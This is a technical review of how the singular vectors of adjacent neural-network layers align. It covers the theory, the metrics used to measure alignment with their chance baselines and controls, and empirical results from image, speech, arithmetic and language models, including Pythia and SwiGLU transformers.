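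The extension to ReLU layers is less certain. If the class means have no negative entries, ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the linear picture can carry over. Perpendicular vectors without negative entries are never nonzero in the same entry, so each unit would respond to at most one class. Garrod and Keating also prove results for ReLU layers and test their predictions in standard networks. However, they cite earlier work which found that complete collapse is not the global minimum in the ReLU version of the model, although training often reaches it anyway. The account also applies only to classification with few classes, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

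### Weights that follow gradients and activations

The neural feature ansatz, which Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Daniel Beaglehole and co-authors proposed in 2023, does not require classes. It relates a layer's input directions to the inputs that matter most for the network's output. Let A_k be the average over the training data of ∇f ∇f^T, where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the input of layer k. The ansatz states that

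W_k^T W_k ∝ A_k

so the layer reads most strongly from the directions to which the output is most sensitive.

In a balanced deep linear network with N layers, repeatedly applying the balance condition gives A_k = (W_k^T W_k)^(N−k+1). A_k and W_k^T W_k therefore have the same eigenvectors in the same order, but they are proportional only for the last layer or when all the nonzero singular values of W_k are equal.

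The ansatz can also imply alignment. By the chain rule, A_k = W_k^T B_k W_k, where B_k is the corresponding average at the layer's output. If A_k has the same eigenvectors as W_k^T W_k, and the singular values of W_k are distinct and nonzero, then the left singular vectors of layer k must be eigenvectors of B_k. At a linear junction, B_k equals A_{k+1}, whose eigenvectors are the right singular vectors of layer k+1 if the ansatz also holds for that layer. The two layers then share singular vectors, though not necessarily in the same order. Across a ReLU, gradients reach only the active units, so B_k and A_{k+1} can differ, and the argument no longer guarantees alignment.

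*Feature Learning as Alignment* (Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala, 2024) studies why the ansatz holds approximately. It attributes this to a match between the left singular vectors of W_k and the gradients at the layer's output. On each example, gradient descent changes W_k by a multiple of the output gradient times the input, so the changes point along gradient directions. The analysis covers the early part of training.

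Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, propose a broader version, the canonical representation hypothesis. For a layer that computes h_b = W h_a, let H_a and H_b be the averages of h h^T for its inputs and outputs, and G_a and G_b the same averages for the gradients of the loss. The hypothesis states that

H_a ∝ G_a ∝ W^T W and H_b ∝ G_b ∝ W W^T

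The proposed cause is a balance between gradient noise, which expands the hidden vectors, and weight decay, which contracts them. The proof assumes that the lengths of the layer's inputs and output gradients barely vary between examples. It also assumes that the averages of several matrices, including W W^T and W^T W, have stopped changing and that the weights are at a local minimum. It assumes nothing about the rest of the network.

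Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions conflict. If the average update is zero and W W^T does not change on average, the updates must have zero variance, but training on small batches normally keeps some noise. They therefore expect some of the six relations to fail. In many of their experiments, at least one relation on the input side and one on the output side held well, and different layers of the same network could satisfy different relations.

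Even one of the relations would align adjacent linear layers. Suppose that H_a ∝ W^T W in every layer. The outputs of layer k then satisfy H_b = W_k H_a W_k^T ∝ (W_k W_k^T)². These outputs are the inputs of layer k+1, so

W_{k+1}^T W_{k+1} ∝ (W_k W_k^T)²

The singular vectors match in order, but the layers are not balanced, because each singular value of the later layer is proportional to the square of the corresponding singular value of the earlier one. If all six relations hold, the nonzero singular values within each layer are equal, as in the class-mean account, so only the shared subspace is well defined, not the individual singular vectors.

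A ReLU can undo this match. Suppose two units receive normally distributed values with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation −0.8. Before the ReLU, the strongest direction is (1, −1), with a variance of 1.8, compared with 0.2 along (1, 1). If h is the vector of the two units' outputs after the ReLU, the average of h h^T has diagonal entries of 0.5 and off-diagonal entries of about 0.014, so (1, 1) becomes slightly stronger than (1, −1). The next layer could therefore align exactly with the strongest direction in its inputs and still read most strongly from a direction perpendicular to the one the previous layer wrote to.

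Residual connections cause a different mismatch. Each block reads the whole residual stream, which is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks. If the block's weights align with its inputs, its leading right singular vectors match the strongest directions in that sum, and the block immediately before it may have contributed little to those directions.

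## How alignment is measured in a trained network

Theory guarantees aligned singular vectors for only a few pairs of adjacent layers in a practical network, so researchers have to measure alignment in trained networks. The overlap matrix for two adjacent layers of width 768 has 589,824 entries. Alignment scores reduce this matrix to one or a few numbers, and different scores discard different information.

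### Matching vectors in order

The most direct score uses the absolute cosines between the earlier layer's left singular vectors u_j and the later layer's right singular vectors v'_k:

A_jk = |⟨u_j, v'_k⟩|

If the layers align in order, the diagonal entries A_jj equal 1. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* plots the first 100 diagonal entries over the course of training and summarizes them by the mean of the first ten:

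a = (A_11 + A_22 + … + A_10,10) / 10

This score follows the definition of layer alignment closely, but it covers only the strongest directions and counts a match only when the two directions have the same rank in their layers. If the top ten directions of two layers match perfectly in reverse order, a is zero. In the thesis, the whole matrix for a small image classifier had most of its signal on the diagonal. That is only one network, so in other networks, directions could still match in a different order when the diagonal values are low.

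Near-ties between singular values cause a more common problem. Consider

W_k = [3.001, 0; 0, 2.999] and W_{k+1} = [3, 0.001; 0.001, 3]

Suppose two adjacent layers have 2×2 weight matrices that both have singular values 3.001 and 2.999, and no entry differs between them by more than 0.001. The first layer's leading left singular vector can still point along (1, 0) while the second layer's leading right singular vector points along (1, 1), 45 degrees away. All four cosines between the first layer's left singular vectors and the second layer's right singular vectors then have absolute value 0.71, although the product of the matrices amplifies every direction by almost exactly 9. When two singular values are this close, a tiny change in the weights can rotate their singular vectors by 45 degrees. A low diagonal entry in the matrix of cosines is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the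 gaps between neighboring singular values.

### Matching subspaces

Comparing whole subspaces avoids this problem. Let U_r contain the first r left singular vectors of the earlier layer, and V'_r the first r right singular vectors of the later one. Their subspace overlap is

‖U_r^T V'_r‖_F² / r

The overlap is 1 if the two sets of vectors span the same subspace and 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular. If the near-tied pair above makes up the top two directions of two larger layers, the overlap at r = 2 stays at 1.

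The overlap is an average over the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of U_r^T V'_r. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) uses the sum of the squared cosines. This sum equals the number of shared dimensions when each direction is either fully shared or perpendicular to the other subspace.

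The individual angles contain more information than their average. Two ten-dimensional subspaces can have an overlap of 0.5 because they share five directions and the other five are orthogonal, or because all ten principal angles are 45 degrees. Only in the first case can some directions pass from one layer to the other without loss.

Subspace overlap does not depend on the order of the vectors or on their gains within the subspace, so a perfect score is a weaker condition than layer alignment. Near-ties between singular values still affect the overlap, but only at the cutoff. If the 10th and 11th singular values of one layer are almost equal, their vectors can swap order, and an overlap of 1 at r = 10 drops to 0.9. Computing the overlap for several values of r shows whether the result depends on the cutoff. Large values of r are uninformative, though, because the overlap is 1 for any two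 layers when r equals the width of the space.

### Weighting directions by gain

The composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021 for attention heads, requires no cutoff:

C = ‖W_{k+1} W_k‖_F / (‖W_{k+1}‖_F ‖W_k‖_F)

Wang shows how it depends on the overlap matrix. Let p_i be the share of the later layer's total squared gain that belongs to its i-th input direction, and q_j the corresponding share for the earlier layer's j-th output direction. Then

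C² = Σ_ij p_i q_j ⟨v'_i, u_j⟩²

The squared score is a weighted average of all the squared cosines, with the most weight on pairs of strong directions. It is 0 only if the later layer maps every output of the earlier layer to zero. It is 1 only if both matrices have rank one and their directions match, so most pairs of perfectly aligned layers score below 1.

The forum post *formalizing composition* describes a variant by Nick Turner and Jack Strand that corrects for this. It divides ‖W_{k+1} W_k‖_F by its largest possible value given the two layers' gains, √(Σ_i σ'_i² σ_i²). The table shows both versions for two-dimensional layers.

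| Gains of each layer | Rotation between layers | First diagonal entry | Composition score | Turner and Strand's variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0° | 1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 3 and 1 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 3 and 1 | 90° | 0 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 3 and 3 | any | undefined | 0.71 | 1 |

The last row shows how the two versions score layers without a strongest direction. The variant always gives them a perfect score. The original gives them the score expected for random directions, which is 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.036 in 768. Wang considers this correct, because a pair of layers that communicates equally over every direction has no selective channel. But it makes a rise in C during training ambiguous, because C also rises when the gains of two already aligned layers become more concentrated, without any direction moving.

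The averaging can also lower the score of a narrow match. If a head writes equally strongly to 64 directions and a later component reads only one of them, the score is 1/√64 = 0.125. *Talking Heads* (2024) reports that raw composition scores were largely noisy and uninterpretable when used to predict interactions between heads in a language model. It reports a much clearer signal after splitting a head's matrix into its rank-one SVD components and scoring each separately. In the example, the matching SVD component would score 1 and the other 63 would score 0.

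Yamagiwa and colleagues object that, because of the gains, a few dominant directions determine the composition score. They compared it with the projection kernel on all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The rank correlations between the two scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either score, they ranged from −0.25 to 0.19. Part of that drop comes from selecting pairs that are high on at least one score, which itself weakens the correlation. Still, the list of strongest connections depends heavily on which score is used.

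The projection kernel was better at picking out heads from a circuit that researchers had already traced. However, it has the opposite weakness, because a direction that a head barely uses counts as much as its strongest one.

### Closeness to rank one

The ratio ‖W‖₂/‖W‖_F divides a layer's top gain by the square root of the sum of its squared gains. It is 1 for a rank-one matrix and 1/√r for a matrix with r equal gains. The ratio depends only on one matrix's singular values, so rotating the layer's output directions doesn't change it. In the table above, every layer with gains 3 and 1 has a ratio of 0.95, whether the top directions of the two layers match or are perpendicular. The tendency toward rank one that Ji and Telgarsky saw in AlexNet is therefore not by itself evidence that its layers aligned.

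### What random directions would score

The absolute cosine between two random unit vectors in d dimensions averages about √(2/(πd)). Two random r-dimensional subspaces have an expected overlap of r/d. For the composition score, Wang proves that C² averages exactly 1/d when one layer's directions are rotated at random, whatever the two layers' singular values. The table gives approximate values at two common widths.

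| Score | 768 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute cosine, or mean of ten diagonal entries | 0.029 | 0.012 |
| Largest cosine between one vector and all those of the other layer | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Overlap of two 10-dimensional subspaces | 0.013 | 0.0024 |
| Largest principal cosine of two 10-dimensional subspaces | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Composition score (root mean square) | 0.036 | 0.016 |

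Chance levels are much higher for scores that involve a search, such as tests of reordered alignment, which look for the best partner of each vector. More comparisons also produce more high scores by chance. GPT-2 small has about 620 million pairs of a neuron in an earlier layer and one in a later layer, and Wang calculates that about 14 of them would have cosines above 0.2 by chance.

A score can also be small even when it is far above chance. In 768 dimensions, the mean of ten random diagonal entries has a standard deviation of about 0.007. A value of 0.05 is three standard deviations above chance, but it corresponds to an angle of 87 degrees. For the 64-dimensional subspaces of two heads in GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues' variance formula gives a chance overlap of 0.083 with a standard deviation of only 0.0017. Studies therefore need to report both the size of the overlap and its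 statistical significance.

### Choices that real architectures force

A convolutional layer stores its weights in a four-dimensional array: output channels, input channels, height and width. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* flattens this array into a matrix with one row per output channel. For a 3 × 3 filter, each right singular vector then has nine entries per input channel, so it cannot be compared directly with the previous layer's left singular vectors. The thesis first matches each position separately and averages over positions, but ultimately uses only the center position because the edges of the filters aligned less well.

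This choice affects the scale of the score. If a unit singular vector is spread evenly over nine positions, its center part has length 1/3, so the inner product of that part with another unit vector cannot exceed 1/3 unless the part is rescaled. The flattened matrix describes only how a patch of the image determines one output position, so it does not give the singular vectors of the layer's full map from image to image.

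Attention heads need separate treatment because each head combines tokens in its own way. The thesis computes the match between W_Q and W_K, and between W_V and W_O, within each head and then averages over heads. Two features of these averages can mislead:

- One head with a score of 0.9 among eleven with scores of 0.1 gives an average of only 0.17.
- A 64-dimensional head has a chance level of 0.10, compared with 0.029 in a 768-dimensional residual stream, so a higher score inside a head may only reflect the smaller space.

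The product W_O W_V is a safer starting point than W_O alone for comparing heads, because a change of basis inside the head can change the singular vectors of W_O but not those of the product. The change of basis also doesn't affect the subspace that W_O spans. In models where several query heads share keys and values, copying the shared matrices to fill out the list of pairs produces many tied scores, which led Yamagiwa and colleagues to leave one such model out of part of their analysis.

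Normalization layers change which input directions a matrix responds to. In most transformers, they multiply each coordinate of the residual stream by a learned gain. If g is the list of gains, the block's input matrix W acts as W diag(g), and the relevant right singular vectors are those of this product. For example, if a matrix responds equally to two coordinates, along (1, 1), and their gains are 3 and 1, the product responds along (3, 1), about 27 degrees away. When batch normalization follows a convolution, its gains are instead combined with the convolution's weights and change that layer's output directions.

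The thesis leaves out all normalization parameters. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that rewriting GPT-2's weights without changing its output substantially changed the composition score, so two studies of the same model can produce different results only because they preprocess the weights differently.

In a network with a residual stream, researchers also have to decide which matrices count as adjacent. The thesis pairs each matrix with the next one. It compares W_O with the MLP's input matrix, the input matrix with the MLP's output matrix, and the output matrix with the next attention block. This keeps the number of comparisons small but misses cases where a block's output is used several layers later. Wang scores all pairs, which measures something different, since a model can have many strong matches between distant layers and little alignment between neighbors. The two MLP matrices have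 a nonlinear function between them, and measuring its effect requires Jacobians at particular inputs.

### Controls

A score above chance may reflect a general property of trained weights or a choice made during the analysis, rather than a match between two particular layers. One control replaces W_k with QW_k, where Q is a random orthogonal matrix. This keeps the singular values and randomizes only the output directions, so any difference in score must come from those directions. Wang derives the exact mean and variance of C² under this rotation, which allows billions of pairs to be tested without sampling.

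Trained weights easily exceed this baseline. In GPT-2 small, 47% of the scores between heads were at least two standard deviations above it. One likely reason is that many components use the same few directions of the residual stream, which raises the score of almost any writer with almost any reader. Yamagiwa and colleagues similarly warn that even the type of pairing closest to their random baseline had a visibly different spread of scores.

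A second control is to run exactly the same analysis on the network at initialization. Before training, only 2–3% of head pairs in Wang's models were more than two standard deviations from the random baseline. This control is especially important when researchers choose what to measure after looking at the scores. For example, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* plots the most aligned of four stacked submatrices for its speech recognition network.

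An analysis can miss real alignment if it swaps the left and right singular vectors. This can happen because some software stores weight matrices transposed, and the swap causes no error message when the matrices are square. Checking the analysis on a randomly initialized network won't reveal the mistake, since there is little alignment to miss. A deep linear network trained from small weights is a useful test because the top singular vectors of its adjacent layers should reach cosines near 1.

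Comparing non-adjacent layers shows whether a match is specific to neighbors. In a residual network, one can compare the left singular vectors of layer k with the right singular vectors of layer k+1, of layer k+5, and of earlier layers, which cannot receive anything layer k writes in the same pass. If all of these score equally high, the layers share directions, and the score is not evidence that neighbors adapted to each other. Wang uses a related comparison to select connections, ranking each pair against the median of pairs of the same type and distance apart.

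In a network without a residual stream, distant layers have unrelated coordinates, so their alignment scores should be at chance level if their widths allow a comparison. A higher score would suggest an artifact. For instance, hidden vectors after a ReLU have no negative entries, which can bring the strongest input directions of many layers closer to the all-ones vector.

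## Weight alignment found in trained networks

The most detailed measurements of trained image, speech and language networks show only weak alignment between adjacent weight matrices. Alignment is stronger in some small networks that learn arithmetic, in a classifier trained on correct labels, and in a transformer trained with very strong weight decay. These exceptions help distinguish the possible causes of alignment in networks where theory guarantees very little.

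### AlexNet and closeness to rank one

Ji and Telgarsky followed their theorem about linear networks with a small experiment on AlexNet, which has convolutional layers, ReLUs and max-pooling layers that keep only the largest value in each small patch. They trained it with stochastic gradient descent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each of the last three, fully connected layers, they computed the ratio ‖W‖₂/‖W‖_F, which equals 1 for a rank-one matrix.

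The ratios were well above the smallest possible values, which occur when all of a layer's gains are equal. This is a weak comparison, because even a random matrix exceeds that minimum. For a large matrix with m rows, n columns and independent random entries, the ratio is about 1/√m + 1/√n.

| Layer (inputs × outputs) | Smallest possible ratio | Ratio for a random matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 0.031 | 0.047 |
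| 4,096 × 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 4,096 × 10 | 0.316 | 0.332 |

Before training, for example, the middle layer's ratio is already about twice its smallest possible value, so the ratio at initialization is a better baseline.

Ji and Telgarsky tried two initializations. PyTorch's default gives the three layers norms of about 37, 37 and 1.8. The other used Gaussian weights and set all three norms to 4. They chose equal norms because, by the norm law, gradient flow keeps them equal. The smaller scale also makes the random part of the two largest matrices about nine times smaller, so a few learned directions can stand out sooner.

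They described the result as a reduced form of alignment. However, they did not compare the singular vectors of adjacent layers, so the experiment supports only the part of the theorem about rank.

### Falling rank without matching directions

In *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) measured rank and alignment separately. They trained four kinds of networks, mostly with settings from earlier work, and tracked one pair of matrices in the middle of each network in detail. Yunis extended the experiments in a doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*.

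| Network | Task | Optimizer | Pair tracked in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, a convolutional network | Classifying photographs (CIFAR-10) | SGD with momentum | 11th and 12th convolutions |
| UNet, a convolutional network with skip connections | Generating handwritten digits (MNIST) | AdamW | 3rd and 4th convolutions |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | Transcribing speech (LibriSpeech) | AdamW | Input matrices of layers 3 and 4 |
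| 12-layer transformer | Predicting text (WikiText-103) | AdamW | The two MLP matrices of layer 8 |

Every pair in the table has a nonlinear function between its two matrices, so the full conservation law for linear layers does not apply to any of these pairs.

To measure rank, Yunis and colleagues converted each matrix's singular values into shares that add up to 1, then divided the entropy of these shares by the largest rank the matrix could have. This normalized effective rank is low when a few singular values dominate. It fell during training in nearly all the matrices of all four networks. The largest singular values grew fastest, and their singular vectors reached their final directions earlier than the others.

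Adjacent layers started out unaligned, as expected from random weights. Soon after training began, slight alignment appeared among the top singular vectors, then faded or spread over more ranks. In the LSTM, a weak alignment signal appeared around the first epoch (one pass through the training data). Yunis and colleagues could not identify a pattern with depth that held across the four networks.

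In Ji and Telgarsky's theorem, low rank and alignment arise together because both follow from the growth of the weights. The four networks fell in rank without much alignment, so the linear theory does not explain the fall. Stopping training too early probably does not explain the weak alignment, because the top singular vectors had largely stopped turning.

Part of the fading could be an artifact of ranking. When two singular values in one layer cross, their vectors swap ranks, which lowers the score even though neither vector has changed direction.

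Each result averages three runs from different random starts. Yunis reports little variation between runs, except that the grokking networks described below began to generalize at different times. Three runs are enough to show that strong alignment is not typical at these settings, but too few to show much about rare outcomes.

### Query and key matrices

Alignment in the transformer was weak except between the query and key matrices, which scored higher than the other pairs in every layer. Yunis and colleagues attribute this to the absence of a nonlinear function between the two matrices.

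This fits the theory of weight decay at linear junctions. The transformer uses sinusoidal position embeddings, which a model normally adds to the token vectors, so the full query-key law applies.

The match with theory is only approximate because the transformer was trained with AdamW, using a peak learning rate of 0.0006 and a weight decay of 0.1. Under gradient flow at those values, the imbalance would halve about every 5,800 steps, but AdamW's rescaled gradients can create new imbalance in the meantime.

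Chance also contributes to the high scores, because query and key vectors have only 64 dimensions in each head. W_V and W_O also meet in a 64-dimensional space with no nonlinear function between them, but Yunis and colleagues do not single out that pair. Neither chance nor the conservation law predicts a difference between query-key pairs and value-output pairs.

### Larger language models

To see whether scale matters, Yunis examined four models from Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The models had 160 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. In the MLP of the seventh layer, alignment was again absent except in the top rank. The top directions aligned much later in the largest model than in the smaller ones.

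The larger models also had less background noise in their cosines and higher average scores. One would expect the lower noise from chance alone, because the two MLP matrices meet in a space of 3,072 dimensions in the smallest of these models and 10,240 in the largest. That increase lowers the average cosine between random directions from 0.014 to 0.008.

The higher scores go against this trend, so they must reflect some real alignment, though possibly very little. The score averages the cosines of the top ten ranks, so a single aligned pair of directions can raise it. If the first pair matched perfectly and the other nine were random, the average in the largest model would be about 0.11.

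### Networks that learn arithmetic

Small networks trained on modular addition often show grokking, in which they fit the training examples early but start to answer new ones correctly only after much more training. Yunis and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on this task under four conditions. They measured the alignment between the embedding matrix, which turns each number into a vector, and the first attention matrix.

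| Share of examples used for training | Weight decay | Accuracy on new examples | Rank and alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | Stays low | No low-rank solution and no comparable alignment |
| 30% | 1.0 | Rises suddenly, long after the training examples fit | Rank falls at the same time, and alignment moves into the top ranks |
| 70% | None | Rises gradually | Similar trend, but less sudden |
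| 90% | None | High | Low rank from early in training, with alignment in the top ranks |

In the grokking run, alignment began early in training among directions with intermediate singular values and then moved toward the top ranks. One explanation is that weight decay shrank the singular values that the final solution did not need, so the matched directions rose in rank without rotating. A score that covers only the top ten ranks would have missed the start of this process.

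The run with 90% of the examples shows that alignment in this transformer does not require weight decay. Its solution also had larger weights, with many singular values above 1, whereas most of those in the grokked network were near zero. Alignment appeared in all three runs that generalized, but four conditions are not enough to establish whether it contributes to generalization or merely accompanies it.

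The pattern only partly held for images. In the thesis, Yunis trained a 12-layer ReLU network on 2,000 handwritten digits, starting from unusually large weights to produce grokking. The network's rank again fell as accuracy on new images rose, but the alignment between its first two layers did not shift to higher-ranked singular vectors. This difference may arise because a ReLU acts between the layers of the image network, while no nonlinear function acts between the transformer's embedding and attention matrices.

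However, a ReLU does not always prevent alignment. Lee found cosines near 1 in five-layer networks that have a ReLU after each of the first four layers and were trained on 40% of the 12,769 possible sums. Lee also measured the stable rank of each layer, which is its total squared gain divided by its largest squared gain. The stable rank started at 256 in layers 2 to 4 and at 113 in layer 5, and the average over these four layers fell to between 6 and 7 within the first 4,000 steps of AdamW training. A stable rank of 6 corresponds to a ratio of 0.41 on Ji and Telgarsky's measure. The layers' strongest directions therefore matched closely while the layers were still far from rank one.

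Lee trained another 512 networks with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every gradient step. For these networks, Lee derived that weight decay aligns neighboring layers where the hidden units between them switch on and off together. Where they do, the two layers behave like linear layers.

The rule explains how one nonlinear network can have both aligned and unaligned pairs of layers, and Lee tested it on three pairs of adjacent layers. It may also explain why larger networks align less, if their hidden units respond to many different input features and so rarely switch on together.

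Weight decay also had far more time to act on Lee's networks. At the AdamW settings, the imbalance between linear layers would halve about every 350 steps under gradient flow, or more than 400 times in 150,000 training steps. For the networks with added noise, it would halve about every 3,500 steps, or nearly 60 times in 200,000 steps. Results from arithmetic networks may therefore not apply to language models trained with weaker decay.

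In these small networks, alignment is related to how layers influence each other's training. Lee copied a network partway through training, made one layer's gains more even in the copy, and then trained both networks under identical conditions. Late in training, the immediate neighbors of the changed layer usually responded most. In the networks with added noise, better-aligned neighbors responded more strongly to each other at every stage of training. In the AdamW networks, this held while the alignment was forming.

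According to Lee, changing either of two aligned layers has similar effects on the network's outputs, so training responds to a change in one by adjusting the other. The experiment concerns how layers learn, so a strong response does not show that the network uses the matched direction to compute an answer.

### True and random labels

A classifier with enough parameters can fit training images even if their labels are random, but it has to memorize each label because the images in a class have nothing in common. Yunis and colleagues used random labels to test whether alignment depends on what a network learns.

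In one experiment, a four-layer network was trained on CIFAR-10, once with true labels and once with random ones. Both runs lasted 300 epochs, using SGD with momentum, a constant learning rate of 0.001 and no weight decay, and both reached zero training error. With true labels, the middle layers became low in rank and stayed aligned until the end. With random labels, the middle layers also aligned at first, but the alignment later disappeared and their rank remained much higher.

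Both versions fit their training data perfectly with the same optimizer, so neither a perfect fit nor the choice of optimizer is enough to keep layers aligned. The class-mean theory of Garrod and Keating does not explain the difference. It assumes that the early part of a network can produce any hidden vectors, so its predictions are the same for true and random labels. It also relies on weight decay, which was not used here.

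Yunis and colleagues suggest that the rank is lower with true labels because images in the same class share structure. If images of trucks share features, a few directions can separate many of them from other images. Memorizing random labels requires finer distinctions between individual images. The thesis adds that alignment may be necessary to pass signals from input to output, but the network trained on random labels also passed enough information to fit every training image.

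The higher rank of weights trained on random labels makes the loss of alignment harder to interpret, because individual singular vectors are less stable when the singular values are closer together. Comparing subspaces of several dimensions would show whether adjacent layers stopped sharing a subspace or only the order of the singular vectors within it changed.

Yunis later repeated the comparison with VGG-16 and an LSTM and again found no clear exception to the pattern. The effect was weaker in both, and the LSTM was too small to memorize all the random labels. The evidence that true labels sustain alignment is therefore strongest for the small fully connected network.

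### Weight decay, initialization and learning rate

Yunis and colleagues also varied the weight decay in their four main networks, using coefficients up to 0.1 for VGG-16 and up to 10 for the other three. Stronger decay lowered the effective rank in every network, and too much decay made the weights collapse toward zero. Tight alignment appeared only in the transformer, and only at a coefficient of 10, which is 100 times its usual value.

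At that value, the imbalance between two linear layers would halve about every 58 steps at the peak learning rate. This could explain close matches inside attention heads, but it does not directly explain why the transformer's two MLP matrices also aligned, since a nonlinear function acts between them.

Very strong decay may make the MLP behave almost linearly. The transformer's settings come from Pythia, which uses GELU units, and a GELU is close to z/2 when its input z is small. If AdamW's updates behaved like random noise, the typical weight would settle near √(η/(2λ)), where η is the learning rate and λ the decay coefficient. With normalized inputs of width 768, the typical input to a hidden unit would then be about 1.5 at the usual decay and 0.15 at 100 times the usual decay.

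For inputs of magnitude 1.5, the GELU passes positive values almost unchanged and suppresses negative ones, but at magnitude 0.15 its output differs from z/2 by only about 12%. With inputs that small, the two MLP matrices would act nearly as adjacent linear layers, so weight decay could align them. This estimate ignores the structure that training puts into the weights, but measuring the inputs to the hidden units would be a simple test.

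The convolutions in VGG-16 did not align closely, even though weight decay had ample time to act. At the network's usual settings, including momentum, weight decay would halve the imbalance between linear layers about every nine epochs. The learning rate stays at its initial value for 82 epochs, long enough to shrink that imbalance about 600-fold. But batch normalization and a ReLU act between the convolutions, and each layer's small filters limit which directions it can use.

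Yunis trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 after multiplying its default initial weights by factors from 0.001 to 1. Smaller initial weights strengthened alignment, as linear theory predicts, but only slightly. A factor of 0.001 makes the initial imbalance a million times smaller, which would ensure close alignment in a linear network trained by gradient flow. The small effect in this network suggests that the main obstacle to alignment was the nonlinear functions rather than the random initialization.

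Yunis compared alignment at learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 in a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10. According to the text of the thesis, alignment was strongest at 0.01, but according to a figure caption, it increased with the learning rate. Alignment was higher at 0.01 than at 0.001 in both descriptions, but they conflict on whether it was higher or lower at 0.1 than at 0.01. The experiment is therefore weak support for Ghosh and colleagues' result that large steps reduce imbalance in linear networks.

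### GELU and SwiGLU language models

*Common Origins, Divergent Destinations*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), follows six language models from four families and reports that the dominant directions of MLPs in adjacent layers align early in training. The alignment begins at the output end and spreads back toward the input.

Pythia and BLOOM, which use GELU, later keep the alignment in their weights, while OLMo-2 and TinyLlama, which use SwiGLU, gradually lose it. The paper attributes this difference to the activation function and argues that early alignment is a priority in transformer training. The SwiGLU models complicate the second claim because they continue training without keeping the alignment, whatever it contributes early on.

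The conservation laws do not predict this split. They do not link individual pairs of blocks across the residual stream, and inside an MLP they constrain SwiGLU units more than GELU units.

The activation function is also hard to separate from the structure around it. SwiGLU, which *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced, uses a different activation function from a plain GELU layer and also adds a multiplicative gate.

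*Learning Less Is More* (2026) addresses the same problem in a study of how attention develops in a model's upper layers. Its experiments include GEGLU, which keeps SwiGLU's gate but uses GELU as the activation. GEGLU reduced the effect studied at least as much as SwiGLU did, which suggests that the gate caused the reduction. Training otherwise identical models with GELU, GEGLU and SwiGLU would show whether the gate also causes alignment to fade.

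*Learning Less Is More* also proposes that a gated MLP weakens a feature until both of the MLP's input matrices respond to it reliably. This would delay the influence of new directions early in training. But in *Common Origins, Divergent Destinations*, GELU and SwiGLU models both align early and diverge only later, so the delay alone does not explain the pattern.

The amount of training may also matter. Pythia and BLOOM trained on roughly 300 to 370 billion tokens, while TinyLlama and OLMo-2 trained on trillions. If alignment fades slowly, it had much longer to fade in the two SwiGLU families. Comparing the models after equal numbers of tokens would help separate these explanations.

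### Why the language-model results can differ

Findings of weak alignment in one study and persistent alignment in another can be compatible, even though both studies include Pythia. Yunis compares each matrix only with the next one, and so never directly compares one layer's MLP with the next layer's MLP, although the residual stream connects them. Adjacent MLPs could therefore be well aligned without raising any of Yunis's scores.

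Measured alignment also depends on how many singular directions are compared. An analysis of only the most dominant directions could find strong alignment even where the average over ten ranks is low. Yunis's Pythia results are consistent with this, because alignment appeared only at the top rank.

The two studies differ more clearly on timing, since the top directions in Yunis's largest Pythia model aligned late. Depth may explain part of this difference. Yunis tracked the seventh layer in every model, which has five layers after it in the smallest model and 25 in the largest. If alignment spreads backward from the output, it must pass through many more layers to reach the seventh in the larger model. This explanation assumes that alignment spreading between layers also affects alignment between the two matrices inside an MLP, the pair Yunis tracked.

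"Dominant directions" can also refer to either input or output directions. Comparing one MLP's output directions with the next MLP's input directions tests whether the later block could read what the earlier one writes. Comparing the output directions of both blocks tests only whether they write to the same part of the residual stream.

Yunis's low scores also cover only a small share of the possible connections between blocks. A 12-layer transformer has 24 attention and MLP blocks, which form 276 pairs, and only 23 of those pairs are immediate neighbors.

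Weight matrices may also be the wrong objects to compare when a nonlinear function acts between them. Yunis suspects that larger networks do align, but only after the activation function and on particular examples. Jacobians capture this dependence on the input, and *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) uses them to measure the overlap between adjacent layers.

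## Alignment between the linearized blocks of residual networks

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* found only a small amount of alignment between the raw weights of neighboring layers, in the top ranks, and it became more diffuse during training. But a nonlinear block responds differently to different inputs, even though its weights are fixed. Near a particular input, a small change δ in the input changes the output by about Jδ, where J is the block's Jacobian matrix at that input. Researchers at the University of Toronto compared these Jacobians between blocks and found much clearer alignment than others had found in weights.

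### What a Jacobian adds to the weights

Consider an MLP block that adds W_out ReLU(W_in h) to the residual stream h. Leaving out the stream's own contribution, the block's Jacobian is

J = W_out D W_in

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each hidden unit that is active at h and a 0 for every other unit. Suppose W_in has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Its two gains are equal, so the weights have no strongest input direction. But if an input activates only the first unit, the Jacobian reads only along (1, 1), and if it activates only the second, the Jacobian reads only along (1, −1).

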